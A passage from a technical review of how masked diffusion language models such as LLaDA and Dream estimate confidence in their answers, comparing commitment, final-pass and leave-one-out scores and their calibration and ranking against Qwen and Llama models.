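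A single draw is very noisy. In the example, it gives either 0 or 1.39, never 0.69. With 16 draws, the estimate typically lands between 0.52 and 0.87, which correspond to probabilities of 0.59 and 0.42. The noise can be worse for longer answers. In a 200-token answer, a draw that masks one token has a weight of 200, so it contributes about 2 if the masked token has a probability of 0.99 and about 241 if the probability is 0.3.

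More draws reduce the noise, but each needs another pass over the prompt and answer. Nie and colleagues suggested 128 draws. A model that writes an answer in 64 steps would then need twice as many passes to score it as to write it. Vazhentsev and colleagues used 16 draws because 128 usually gave no better ranking.

Even with many draws, the Monte Carlo bound may not detect errors well. *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sampled five answers to each question in four sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems, and tested whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. For LLaDA, the bound had an average AUROC of 0.532 with one draw and 0.573 with 32. For Dream, the average was 0.506 with either number of draws, so noise can't be the whole problem. Like an autoregressive model's sequence probability,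 the bound mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. It is also unavailable for DiffusionGemma, which has no mask token.

### Commitment confidence

The sampler has already computed a probability for every token at the step when it committed it, so reading off these values costs nothing. If the sampler committed token $i$ at step $t_i$, when the partial text was $x_{t_i}$, the average negative log-probability at commitment is

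$$\mathrm{CommitNLL}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p_\theta(x^i \mid x_{t_i}).$$

Its exponential with the sign reversed, $\exp(-\mathrm{CommitNLL})$, is the geometric mean of the commitment probabilities.

If the sampler commits one token per step, it first writes "New" with probability 0.5 and then "York" with probability 1.0. The product is 0.5, the true probability of "New York". Commitment confidence here follows the chain rule exactly, in the order the sampler chose. The 0.5 also reflects the probability the model gave to another answer, because the sampler recorded it before any token had ruled out "Los Angeles".

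If the sampler commits both tokens in one step, it records 0.5 for each. It may write "New York" or "New Angeles", and both get the same score. The product for "New York" is now 0.25, although the model and the answer are unchanged. Commitment confidence therefore depends partly on the sampler. A faster setting, which commits more tokens per step, changes the scores of identical answers, and those scores don't reflect the mismatched tokens that parallel writing causes.

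Selection also distorts the recorded probabilities, because the sampler commits tokens where their probability is highest. Suppose five masked positions each have a best guess with a 70% chance of being right, and the network estimates those chances as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The estimates are correct on average, but the sampler commits the position with the highest one and records 0.9 for a guess with a true chance of 70%. At the next step, the network re-estimates the other four and the sampler again records the highest value. Some of the later increase in confidence is justified, since each committed token adds context, but some of it comes from selecting estimates that happen to be too high. A threshold increases the distortion, because if the sampler commits only tokens above 0.95, almost every recorded value lies between 0.95 and 1.

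In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) attribute the overconfidence of diffusion models to committing each token when its probability peaks, which they say produces high confidence as a mechanical by-product. This is plausible, but their measurements suggest that it is not the main cause, since LLaDA was just as overconfident when they scored the finished text instead.

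### Final-pass confidence

Scoring the finished text takes one more pass. The network receives the prompt and the complete answer, with nothing masked, and outputs a distribution at every position. The score is built from the probabilities of the tokens that are actually there. Li, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *The Confidence Paradox*, take their average,

$$c(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x^i \mid x).$$

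Zhong and colleagues call their version DiSE. It averages the logarithms instead, over a chosen set of positions $U$:

$$\mathrm{DiSE}(x) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U}\ln p_\theta(x^i \mid x).$$

The DiSE paper describes DiSE as the probability that the model regenerates its own text. When $U$ covers the whole answer, DiSE is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the final-pass probabilities.

The $x$ to the right of the bar includes $x^i$, so the network receives the token whose probability it is supposed to estimate. An autoregressive model never receives the token it is predicting, and a masked diffusion model is not trained to predict tokens it receives, because the loss covers only masked positions. At visible positions, the network could therefore copy its input and give every token a probability of 1.0, or it could ignore each token and predict it from its neighbours.

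A network that copies the visible tokens would give "New York" 1.0 and 1.0, and so would one that ignores the token at each position and predicts it from the other. For "New Angeles", the copying network would still give 1.0 and 1.0, but the other would give 0 and 0, because it would predict "Los" before "Angeles" and "York" after "New". Whether final-pass confidence can detect a clash depends on where a given network lies between these extremes, which can only be determined by experiment.

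Zhong and colleagues did two such experiments. In the first, they replaced one token in a complete text with a random token and looked at the network's prediction for that position. The original token was among the five most likely in 89% of 20,000 trials, and among the ten most likely in 96%. In the second, they compared the network's predicted distributions when the position held the original token, a mask or a random token, in 2,509 cases. The distribution predicted with a mask was much closer to the one predicted with the original token than to the one predicted with a random token.

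So the network does not just copy the token it sees. When the right token is in place, a final pass gives roughly the distribution that masking it would have given. But the random token did change the prediction, so a visible token has some influence on its own score. A random word is also easier to reject than a wrong digit in a calculation, which fits its surroundings far better. These two tests don't measure how much the wrong digit's presence would raise its own probability.

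DiSE did better than the Monte Carlo bound with a fraction of the computation. Its average AUROC for LLaDA was 0.637, against 0.573 for the bound with 32 draws. For LLaDA-1.5, a version further trained on human preferences, the figures were 0.592 and 0.567, and for Dream they were 0.544 and 0.506. These scores are only a little better than guessing, but they can still help in choosing among answers. Taking the answer DiSE scored highest out of five raised LLaDA's average accuracy from 52.2% for a single answer to 57.4%, compared with 54.8% using the Monte Carlo bound with 32 draws.

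Zhong and colleagues also used DiSE to adjust LLaDA's preset response length. Their procedure lengthens the answer one token at a time, rewrites its end, and keeps the longer version if its DiSE score improves. Average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 53.8%.

They also tested DiSE on multiple-choice science questions, by scoring each option as a response and picking the best. On ARC-Challenge, which has school-level questions, LLaDA's accuracy was 54.2% with DiSE and 47.8% with 32 Monte Carlo draws. On GPQA, which has graduate-level questions with four options each, it was 30.1% with DiSE and 28.6% with Monte Carlo, little better than guessing. For ARC-Challenge, $U$ contained only the last two tokens of the prompt, and for GPQA the last seven tokens of the prompt and the first two of the response. On ARC-Challenge, the score therefore measures how predictable an option makes the end of the question,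 so it can be used to pick answers but no longer estimates an answer's probability.

### Leave-one-out confidence

One can stop the network from using the token it scores by masking that token alone and leaving everything else visible. Writing $x^{\setminus i}$ for the text without token $i$, the leave-one-out score is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{\setminus i})\right).$$

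Unlike a final pass, this gives the network a kind of input that its training included, a text with few masks. But it takes $L$ copies of the text, each with a different token masked. Yadav and colleagues used the procedure to look for typing errors in prompts and processed the copies in batches of 16. At that batch size, a 200-token answer would need 13 batches. Batching saves time on a large processor, but the amount of computation is still that of 200 separate passes.

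In the example, "New" makes "York" certain and "York" makes "New" certain, so "New York" gets a leave-one-out confidence of 1.0. "Los Angeles" also gets 1.0. This score measures whether each token fits the rest, not the probability of the answer, since two answers that exclude each other can't both have a probability of 1. It correctly gives "New Angeles" 0, but it doesn't show that the model gave "New York" and "Los Angeles" equal probability.

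A related weakness appears in longer texts. If a solution states its result three times and one occurrence is masked, the network can copy the result from the other two, so it gets a high score even if it is wrong. Like final-pass confidence, this score doesn't help detect errors that the rest of the text repeats or builds on, though both help detect errors that leave a visible contradiction.

The two scores are easy to confuse in print. Yadav and colleagues define diffusion confidence with the leave-one-out formula above, but they describe computing it in a single pass over the finished answer. One pass with nothing masked can't produce leave-one-out probabilities, so their main results are best read as final-pass results. Their score also differs from the one Li and colleagues use, because it takes the highest probability at each position, whichever token it belongs to.

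The probability of the token in the text and the highest probability at its position differ when the network assigns more probability to another token. Suppose that in the final pass over "New Angeles", the network gives "Los" 0.9 and "New" 0.1 at the first position. Using the highest probability as the confidence score gives 0.9 and hides the likely error that the 0.1 for "New" would reveal. The highest probability is never lower than the probability of the token in the text, and the gap is largest where the network strongly favors a different token.

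An ablation in the same paper shows how much the definition of confidence affects calibration. It reports the average ECE over three sets of 200 questions, covering trivia (TriviaQA), school science (ARC-Challenge) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). Each confidence score is a geometric mean over tokens.

| Model | Final pass, most likely token | Final pass, token in the text | Probability at commitment |
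|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.433 | 0.390 | 0.385 |
| Dream-7B | 0.319 | 0.298 | not available |

Using the maximum makes the error somewhat larger, as expected. For LLaDA, the errors for final-pass and commitment confidence differ by only 0.005, and under every definition in the table the error stays well above the 0.19 of the two autoregressive models in the study. This is evidence against selection as the main source of overconfidence, because the final pass does not select favourable moments, although it does score a text that the selection rule helped to write. The table does not include leave-one-out confidence, so it does not show how well calibrated that measure is on finished answers.

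### From tokens to a whole answer

Each of these methods except the Monte Carlo bound gives a list of token probabilities, which then have to be combined into one score. Li and colleagues compared three ways of combining them on a subset of GSM8K, using final-pass probabilities from LLaDA. The arithmetic mean had an AUROC of about 0.855, the geometric mean 0.84 and the minimum 0.72.

The two means are close because most of the probabilities are close to 1, where $p$ and $1 + \ln p$ are nearly the same. The minimum scores the whole answer by its least certain token. In a worked solution of a hundred words or more, that token may well be an arbitrary choice of phrase instead of a doubtful number. For the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B, however, the minimum ranked answers better than the mean, with an AUROC of 0.663 against 0.611, but its calibration was much worse.

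In the ablation by Yadav and colleagues, replacing the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean changed the ECE by at most 0.002 for the two diffusion models. Using the minimum instead lowered the ECE from 0.433 to 0.360 for LLaDA but raised it from 0.319 to 0.335 for Dream.

The choice of tokens to include can matter more than how they are averaged. Zhong and colleagues compared DiSE over the whole text with DiSE over the last ten tokens before the end-of-text markers, where the answer usually appears. For LLaDA on GSM8K with 512-token responses, the AUROC was 0.560 with the whole text and 0.658 with the last ten tokens. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the whole text did better at every response length, with an AUROC of 0.698 against 0.622 at 512 tokens. Including the end-of-text markers that fill the unused part of a response made the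 ranking worse. Zhong and colleagues use the last ten tokens by default for all four problem sets, so the Countdown results above understate what the method can do there. A user with a new task would have to test which tokens to score.

### Which score ranks answers best

On GSM8K, final-pass confidence separated LLaDA's right answers from its wrong ones much better than scores that Li and colleagues recorded during denoising:

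| Score for LLaDA-8B on GSM8K | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Final pass over the finished text | 0.826 | 0.312 |
| Mean over the last 8 of 128 steps | 0.731 | 0.370 |
| Mean over all steps | 0.724 | 0.370 |
| Last step only | 0.547 | 0.371 |

The best of the step scores, a mean over the last 32 steps, reached 0.761. At each step, these scores average the probabilities of all tokens already in place, so they don't measure commitment confidence. A token committed at step 10 is counted again, as a visible token, at every later step. The averages stay around 0.999, which makes it hard to tell one answer from another.

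Average confidence is practically 100% in the last denoising step but about 94% in the final pass over the finished text. The gap is strange because the network's input is almost the same in both cases. With 128 steps for a 512-token response, only about four masks should remain before the last step. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Until someone does, it is safer to conclude that the separate pass worked well in their setup, and that probabilities from the last step are a poor replacement for it.

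Vazhentsev and colleagues found the same weakness in the last step, but a different measure performed best. They tested four models on eight datasets, and the table shows the mean prediction rejection ratio (PRR) over the datasets. ReFusion is another masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Commitment confidence | Monte Carlo bound | Monte Carlo bound per token | Sequence probability from the last step |
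|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Dream | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| ReFusion | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.30 | – | – | 0.20 |

Commitment confidence beat the Monte Carlo bound for every model that allows the comparison, and it needs no extra passes. For LLaDA-1.5, it came close to the 0.36 reached by the best standard method that compares several sampled answers. Dividing the Monte Carlo bound by answer length made it work worse for LLaDA-1.5 and better for Dream, so there is no safe default. Among the scores that take little compute, the average entropy over all steps did slightly better than commitment confidence for ReFusion and DiffusionGemma.

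The two studies differ in many ways, so these results don't contradict the finding that the final pass works best on GSM8K. Li and colleagues compared scores for the original LLaDA-8B on one set of arithmetic problems, while the 0.33 is LLaDA-1.5's average over translation, summarisation, trivia, conversation, exam questions and arithmetic. On GSM8K alone, LLaDA-1.5 had a PRR of 0.30 with commitment confidence, 0.23 with the Monte Carlo bound and 0.09 with the last-step probability.

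The metrics aren't interchangeable either. The PRR here includes graded quality scores for translations and summaries, and Vazhentsev and colleagues computed it only up to the rejection of half the answers. As a rough comparison, DiffusionGemma's commitment confidence had a mean PRR of 0.30 and a mean AUROC of 0.635. Most importantly, neither study tested the other's preferred score. Li and colleagues did not isolate the probability at commitment, and Vazhentsev and colleagues took their token probabilities from the last denoising step, not from a separate pass.

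Studies can report different results for the same confidence score because they test it on different tasks. With the same LLaDA model, final-pass confidence over the whole text had an AUROC of 0.826 on GSM8K in one study and between 0.56 and 0.60 in the work of Zhong and colleagues. The first study took one answer to each question and ranked answers across questions, so a score could do well just by being higher on easy questions. Zhong and colleagues used the score to identify which of five answers to the same question were right, where the question's difficulty doesn't help. The first result is relevant to a system that decides which questions to answer, and the second to one that picks the best of several drafts.

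The New York example suggests why the best score might depend on the task. When a model is unsure of a fact, several coherent answers compete. Commitment confidence can capture that competition, which disappears once one answer is complete. In a calculation, an error tends to contradict other lines, and a pass over the finished text can detect the contradiction. The available numbers fit this account. On TriviaQA, final-pass confidence had an AUROC of only 0.533 for LLaDA-8B, close to guessing, while commitment confidence had a PRR of 0.43 for LLaDA-1.5, higher than its 0.30 on GSM8K. But the models, samplers and answer lengths differed, so this remains a hypothesis. Yadav and colleagues computed both scores for the same LLaDA answers, including trivia and arithmetic. However, their only ranking result is an AUROC range of 0.62 to 0.77 covering both diffusion models and all definitions, so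 it is still unclear which score is better for which task.

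## Calibration and ranking measured side by side

Two 2026 studies gave diffusion and autoregressive models the same questions and measured both calibration and ranking. The diffusion models were usually worse calibrated. They often ranked their answers better, but this advantage varied with the task and with the autoregressive model they were compared with.

### LLaDA against Qwen and Llama

Li and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA-8B with those of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the models on TriviaQA and four sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, the similar SVAMP, GSM-Hard (word problems with unwieldy numbers) and MATH-500 (competition problems). Each model wrote one answer per question, always choosing the most likely token, and reasoned step by step on the mathematics. LLaDA used 128 denoising steps.

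Confidence was the arithmetic mean of an answer's token probabilities, taken from the final pass for LLaDA and during generation for Qwen and Llama.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaDA-8B | 62.9% | 0.312 | 0.826 | 94.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 0.117 | 0.611 | 91.5% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2% | 0.090 | 0.737 | 91.2% |
| SVAMP | LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 0.108 | 0.680 | 97.0% |
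| | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.1% | 0.102 | 0.560 | 93.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3% | 0.071 | 0.790 | 91.4% |
| MATH-500 | LLaDA-8B | 15.6% | 0.735 | 0.836 | 89.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.8% | 0.496 | 0.549 | 96.4% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.8% | 0.339 | 0.576 | 90.7% |
| GSM-Hard | LLaDA-8B | 24.8% | 0.682 | 0.690 | 93.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4% | 0.419 | 0.671 | 94.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1% | 0.578 | 0.691 | 89.9% |
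| TriviaQA | LLaDA-8B | 43.4% | 0.560 | 0.533 | 99.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.8% | 0.303 | 0.850 | 88.1% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.5% | 0.131 | 0.839 | 86.6% |

The last column helps explain the ECE. ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals that sum.

LLaDA had the largest ECE on every task, but on GSM8K it was hardly more confident than Qwen. Each model's ECE on GSM8K is the same with 10, 15 or 30 bins, which suggests that both are overconfident throughout. In that case, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives about 94.1% for LLaDA and 91.5% for Qwen. Of the 19.5 percentage point difference in ECE, 2.6 points come from LLaDA's higher confidence and 16.9 from its lower accuracy. On MATH-500 and GSM-Hard, LLaDA was probably a little less confident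 than Qwen, and its ECE was higher only because it got far more problems wrong. On TriviaQA, LLaDA's confidence was close to 99% while Qwen's was at most 88%, so excess confidence explains a good part of the gap in ECE.

The results by answer length also suggest that the difference in accuracy does not fully explain the ranking gap on GSM8K. Li and colleagues divided each model's GSM8K answers into three equal groups by number of words. On the longest third of its answers, Qwen's accuracy was 62.9%, the same as LLaDA's over the whole test. Qwen's ECE in that group was 0.284, close to LLaDA's 0.312, but its AUROC was only 0.585. So at the same accuracy, Qwen was nearly as badly calibrated as LLaDA and still ranked its answers much worse. The comparison is rough because it uses only Qwen's longest answers but all of LLaDA's.

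LLaDA's average confidence also barely responds to difficulty. Li and colleagues sorted the 1,319 GSM8K problems by the number of arithmetic operations in the reference solution:

| Operations | Problems | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 279 | 72.4% | 0.218 | 94.2% |
| 5–7 | 414 | 66.7% | 0.281 | 94.8% |
| 8–10 | 355 | 59.4% | 0.341 | 93.5% |
| 11 or more | 271 | 52.0% | 0.417 | 93.7% |

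Accuracy fell by 20 points from the easiest of the four GSM8K groups to the hardest, but average confidence barely changed. Difficulty, at least as measured by operation count, therefore can't explain much of LLaDA's AUROC of 0.826. Within each group, confidence still correlated with correctness, although the correlation weakened from 0.50 to 0.34. On MATH-500, the ECE rose from 0.634 at the lowest of five difficulty levels to 0.813 at the highest.

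LLaDA had a higher AUROC than Qwen on all four mathematics sets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.170 to 0.259 on GSM8K, but the difference on GSM-Hard was only 0.019. LLaDA's AUROC was higher than Llama's on GSM8K and MATH-500, level with it on GSM-Hard and clearly lower on SVAMP. On TriviaQA, LLaDA's confidence was almost useless for ranking, while both autoregressive models had AUROCs above 0.83.

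Qwen can also catch up with LLaDA on GSM8K by answering each problem more than once. Li and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem, measured their self-consistency, and took the most common answer as final. Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.611 to 0.863, above LLaDA's 0.826, and its accuracy rose from 79.8% to 89.4%. Two other measures of agreement, computed from the same samples, gave almost the same AUROC. Sampling five solutions took 39 seconds per problem, compared with 8 for LLaDA and 6 for a single answer from Qwen. On GSM8K, then, an autoregressive model can match or beat the ranking from LLaDA's probabilities, but it takes about five times as long. Even without the extra samples, Qwen's higher accuracy gives it the better overall trade-off between questions answered and errors made.

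Li and colleagues also tested three related diffusion models on 200 GSM8K problems. LLaDA2.0-mini, the smaller of the two LLaDA2.0 models, had an AUROC of 0.798 and an ECE of 0.700. A version with the extra training that sharpens correct predictions had an AUROC of 0.824 and an ECE of 0.748, and a fine-tuned LLaDA-8B had an AUROC of 0.839 and an ECE of 0.481. All three models therefore ranked their answers well. But an overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.700 only if its accuracy is 30% or lower, and the developers of LLaDA2.0-mini measured 94% on GSM8K. There was probably a problem with the sampler settings, the length limit or the reading of answers, so these ECE figures are a poor guide to the model's calibration in normal use.

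### Two pairs of similar size

Yadav and colleagues compared LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, on 200 questions from each of TriviaQA, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. They ran the diffusion models with the samplers their developers recommend. Confidence was the geometric mean of token probabilities, and for the diffusion models they used the highest probability at each position in the final pass.

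| Task | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | LLaDA-8B | 18.5% | 99.9% | 0.814 | 0.617 |
| | LLaMA-3-8B | 54.5% | 83.7% | 0.292 | 0.627 |
| | Dream-7B | 22.0% | 99.0% | 0.740 | 0.707 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 85.2% | 0.535 | 0.681 |
| GSM8K | LLaDA-8B | 62.5% | 97.6% | 0.351 | 0.681 |
| | LLaMA-3-8B | 46.0% | 82.1% | 0.362 | 0.527 |
| | Dream-7B | 19.0% | 98.3% | 0.183 | 0.516 |
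| | Qwen2.5-7B | 82.5% | 91.1% | 0.131 | 0.569 |
| ARC-Challenge | LLaDA-8B | 86.0% | 100.0% | 0.140 | 0.772 |
| | LLaMA-3-8B | 84.0% | 76.8% | 0.077 | 0.520 |
| | Dream-7B | 81.5% | 99.4% | 0.144 | 0.745 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 90.0% | 87.3% | 0.118 | 0.706 |

The autoregressive model had the lower ECE in five of the six comparisons, and the diffusion model had the higher AUROC in four. The diffusion models were also more confident, averaging at least 97.6% on every task, while no autoregressive model averaged more than 91.1%. The one exception on ECE, GSM8K, shows how much ECE depends on accuracy. LLaDA was 15.5 points more confident than LLaMA-3 on this task but also 16.5 points more accurate, and the two had almost the same ECE.

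Confidence scores can be nearly identical across answers and still rank them. LLaDA's mean confidence on ARC-Challenge rounds to 100.0%, yet its AUROC of 0.772 is the highest in the table.

Dream's accuracies in this table are inconsistent with its ECE and mean confidence. On GSM8K, a mean confidence of 98.3% and an accuracy of 19.0% would require an ECE of at least 0.793. The reported ECE is 0.183, which would require an accuracy of at least 80%. The same calculation gives a minimum accuracy of 25% on TriviaQA, where the table lists 22.0%, and 85% on ARC-Challenge, where it lists 81.5%. Yadav and colleagues warn that the default sampler in a widely used software library, which uncovers Dream's tokens in random order, makes the model three to four times worse on tasks with long outputs. The accuracies may come from a run with that sampler and the calibration figures from a later run with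 the recommended one, but this is a guess, and it would fit GSM8K best. Dream's results are provisional until someone corrects the numbers.

The paper's test of alternative definitions of confidence contains a smaller discrepancy. For three of the four models, the average ECE over the three tasks differs from the table above, even though both use the same definition of confidence. LLaMA-3, for instance, averages 0.244 in this test and 0.187 in the table.

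The four wins in six for ranking are also weaker evidence than they look, because 200 questions give only a rough estimate of AUROC. By a standard approximation that treats the two models' results as independent, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.06 or 0.07. Only LLaDA's leads over LLaMA-3 on GSM8K (0.154) and ARC-Challenge (0.252) are more than twice that size, and in both cases LLaMA-3 was close to guessing. Dream and Qwen are better matched because they share an architecture and a starting point, and their differences of +0.026, −0.053 and +0.039 give no sign of a ranking advantage for diffusion.

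LLaMA-3's poor ranking on GSM8K didn't last. A month later, the same researchers measured all four models again on 400 GSM8K problems for *Unsure but Certain*, which is mainly about prompts with typing errors. The table shows the AUROC on error-free prompts:

| GSM8K, clean prompts | Problems | LLaDA | Llama | Dream | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1,319 | 0.826 | 0.737 (version 3.1) | – | 0.611 |
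| Yadav and colleagues | 200 | 0.681 | 0.527 (version 3) | 0.516 | 0.569 |
| *Unsure but Certain* | 400 | 0.666 | 0.741 (version 3) | 0.565 | 0.624 |

LLaMA-3 went from well behind LLaDA in the earlier study to well ahead of it in the later one. The later study scored diffusion models by commitment confidence, but that can't have affected LLaMA-3's score, which was a geometric mean of next-token probabilities both times. The reversal is also too large to be chance, so some other part of the setup must matter a great deal, and neither paper identifies it. The most stable finding across the three studies is that LLaDA ranks its GSM8K answers better than Qwen does. This doesn't show a general advantage for diffusion models, since Dream ranked worse than Qwen both times and LLaDA ranked worse than a Llama model once.

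### Code and content moderation

The same ranking advantage might also appear in programs, because a program, like a calculation, has parts that must fit together. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each programming problem several times and checked the attempts with unit tests. They measured how often a passing attempt had higher confidence than a failing attempt at the same problem (AUROC), so differences in difficulty between problems couldn't raise the score. DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion model for code, had an AUROC of 0.838 when confidence was the negative average entropy over the finished program, and 0.798 when it was the average log-probability with the whole response masked. Qwen2.5-Coder, an autoregressive model, had an AUROC of 0.703 using the log-probability of its program.

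The gap is similar in size to some of those on GSM8K, but the sample is small. Only problems with both passing and failing attempts counted, which left 19 problems and 95 attempts for DiffuCoder, and 56 different problems and 448 attempts for Qwen. Miglani and colleagues point out that the models' training and the task samples also differ, so the result can't isolate the effect of the architecture.

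A diffusion model can avoid overconfidence, as one did in content moderation. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduced LLaDA-Guard, a masked diffusion model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Its average ECE of 0.0875 was the lowest of the moderation models compared, and it made few errors with a confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers in the comparison, was considerably worse on both measures. LLaDA-Guard assesses the text under each possible label and compares the results, whereas its competitors predict the label directly. Its confidence therefore comes from comparing alternatives, not from averaging token probabilities over an answer it has already written. Overconfidence seems to depend at least partly on the scoring method and the task.

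### Whether the score measures internal consistency

Li and colleagues suggest that LLaDA ranks answers well in mathematics and badly in trivia because final-pass confidence measures how well the parts of an answer fit together. If a solution says that 23 + 45 = 72, the 72 is inconsistent with the 23 and 45, but an answer that places Yale University in Boston is as coherent as one that correctly places it in New Haven. Confidence would also be too high in general, because most solutions, right or wrong, are largely coherent.

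To test this, they built pairs of short texts that were identical except for one answer, which was right in one text and wrong in the other. The answer was a sum in 500 arithmetic pairs and a response to a TriviaQA question in 500 factual pairs. They then measured the average probability of the answer's tokens in each text.

| Substitution | Model | Right version | Wrong version | Drop in points | AUROC |
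|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | LLaDA-8B | 98.7% | 73.1% | 25.6 | 0.996 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8% | 57.3% | 40.5 | 1.000 |
| Factual | LLaDA-8B | 88.8% | 86.6% | 2.2 | 0.571 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 13.5% | 17.9 | 0.734 |

LLaDA's probabilities fell much more for wrong sums than for wrong facts, as the explanation predicts. But Qwen's fell even further for wrong sums, by 40.5 points, and separated right from wrong perfectly. Since Qwen's AUROC on whole GSM8K solutions was 0.611 and LLaDA's was 0.826, sensitivity to wrong sums can't explain LLaDA's advantage there. The probe does help explain why LLaDA is weak on trivia, where it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones and Qwen did so fairly well.

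The explanation could still hold for errors that a model makes itself, as opposed to errors that a researcher inserts. Qwen would be unlikely to write 23 + 45 = 72, so it gives the inserted 72 a low probability. When Qwen makes its own error while decoding by the most likely token, the wrong token was the one it rated most probable, and later text can't change that probability. LLaDA's final pass scores the same position again with the rest of the solution in view, so a contradiction three lines later can still lower the score. If this is right, the advantage comes from scoring tokens again once the solution is complete. One could test this by collecting solutions that each model got wrong, finding the first false step, and checking whether its probability falls between commitment and the final pass. Li and colleagues didn't run this test, and they make no causal claim about denoising.

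The rereading also makes the comparison uneven. Li and colleagues call both scores "single-pass" because each model writes one answer, but LLaDA gets an extra pass over the finished text and Qwen doesn't. An autoregressive model can also reread its answer, so comparing LLaDA's score with Qwen's P(True) would show how much of LLaDA's lead comes from the extra pass and how much from context on both sides.

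Other results fit the explanation less well. Both diffusion models had their highest AUROC on ARC-Challenge, where the prompts told the models to reply with just a letter, so there was no chain of steps to check for contradictions. Perhaps the pass checks the letter against the question and the options, but then the explanation covers more than the coherence of a solution, and it is harder to say why it shouldn't also cover trivia.

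Li and colleagues also tested LLaDA on logical puzzles that ask for the order of three objects. A wrong order contradicts the clues, so one would expect the model to be less confident in wrong answers. Accuracy was 86.8%, but right answers were on average only 0.08 points more confident than wrong ones, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.04. Li and colleagues group these puzzles with trivia, as tasks where a wrong answer can still read smoothly. That may be true, but many wrong solutions to word problems could be described the same way. Without a way to measure in advance how strongly a task constrains its answers, this explanation can fit almost any pattern of results.

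For now it is a reasonable explanation of the contrast between GSM8K and TriviaQA in one diffusion model. That contrast was smaller in the study by Yadav and colleagues, where LLaDA's AUROC was 0.681 on GSM8K and 0.617 on TriviaQA, a difference within sampling error. In the same study, Dream did much better on trivia than on arithmetic.

### What else differs between the models

**Tokens per step.** In both comparisons, LLaDA generated GSM8K responses of up to 512 tokens in 128 steps, so the sampler committed four tokens at a time. Committing tokens in parallel can produce mismatched tokens, which lower LLaDA's accuracy and so raise its ECE. They may also make its ranking look better, because a final pass should detect them. Dream, which committed one token per step, had an AUROC of only 0.516 on GSM8K. However, LLaDA also committed one token per step on ARC-Challenge, where responses had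 at most 128 tokens, and its AUROC there was 0.772. Running LLaDA on GSM8K with 512 steps and comparing its ranking with that of the 128-step run would show how much the sampler contributes.

Accuracy, ECE and AUROC all depend on a program that marks answers right or wrong. In the study by Li and colleagues, LLaDA scored 0% on true-or-false logical expressions, with a mean confidence of 97.8%. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the program most likely failed to recognise the answers. For mathematics, the program extracted a final number and compared it with the reference. This can mark correct answers wrong on MATH-500, where many answers are formulas or intervals. The low accuracies on that set, and perhaps some of LLaDA's AUROC of 0.836, could partly reflect which answers were plain numbers.

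A similar fault might explain LLaMA-3's unstable results, though the published figures aren't enough to check this. Yadav and colleagues asked the model to give the final number after a special marker and found an accuracy of 46.0% on GSM8K, while Li and colleagues found 82.2% for the slightly newer Llama 3.1. If the grading program rejected correct solutions that lacked the marker, the model's confidence would have been a poor predictor of the program's verdicts, and its AUROC would have moved towards 0.5.

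**Training.** LLaDA was pretrained on far less text than LLaMA-3, and Qwen2.5 on the most, at 18 trillion tokens. Less factual knowledge alone would lower LLaDA's accuracy on trivia. Nie and colleagues then trained LLaDA to follow instructions on 4.5 million examples, without the reinforcement learning that the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models received in some form. Training on preferences tends to make autoregressive models overconfident, so this difference should have helped LLaDA's calibration. LLaDA was still worse calibrated, so its lower accuracy and the choice of score are the more likely causes.

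**Number of models.** The two comparisons rest mainly on two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and on Llama and Qwen models from 2024, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues computed their confidence interval by resampling the questions, so it accounts for variation across questions but not across models. The disagreement between LLaDA and Dream suggests that variation across models is large.

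The cleanest way to compare the two kinds of model would be to train them on the same data. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) did this on a small scale, with 50 million tokens of children's stories and 20,000 training steps for each model. The autoregressive model had 124 million parameters and the diffusion model 163 million. The autoregressive model began to overfit after 14,000 steps, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. The diffusion model's stories were more varied but had more grammatical errors. Vicentino measured loss, speed and diversity but not calibration, and the two models' losses aren't comparable. The trained models are public, so one could check the calibration of their token predictions on unseen stories. They would be little use for ranking answers, because children's stories don't teach a model to answer questions.

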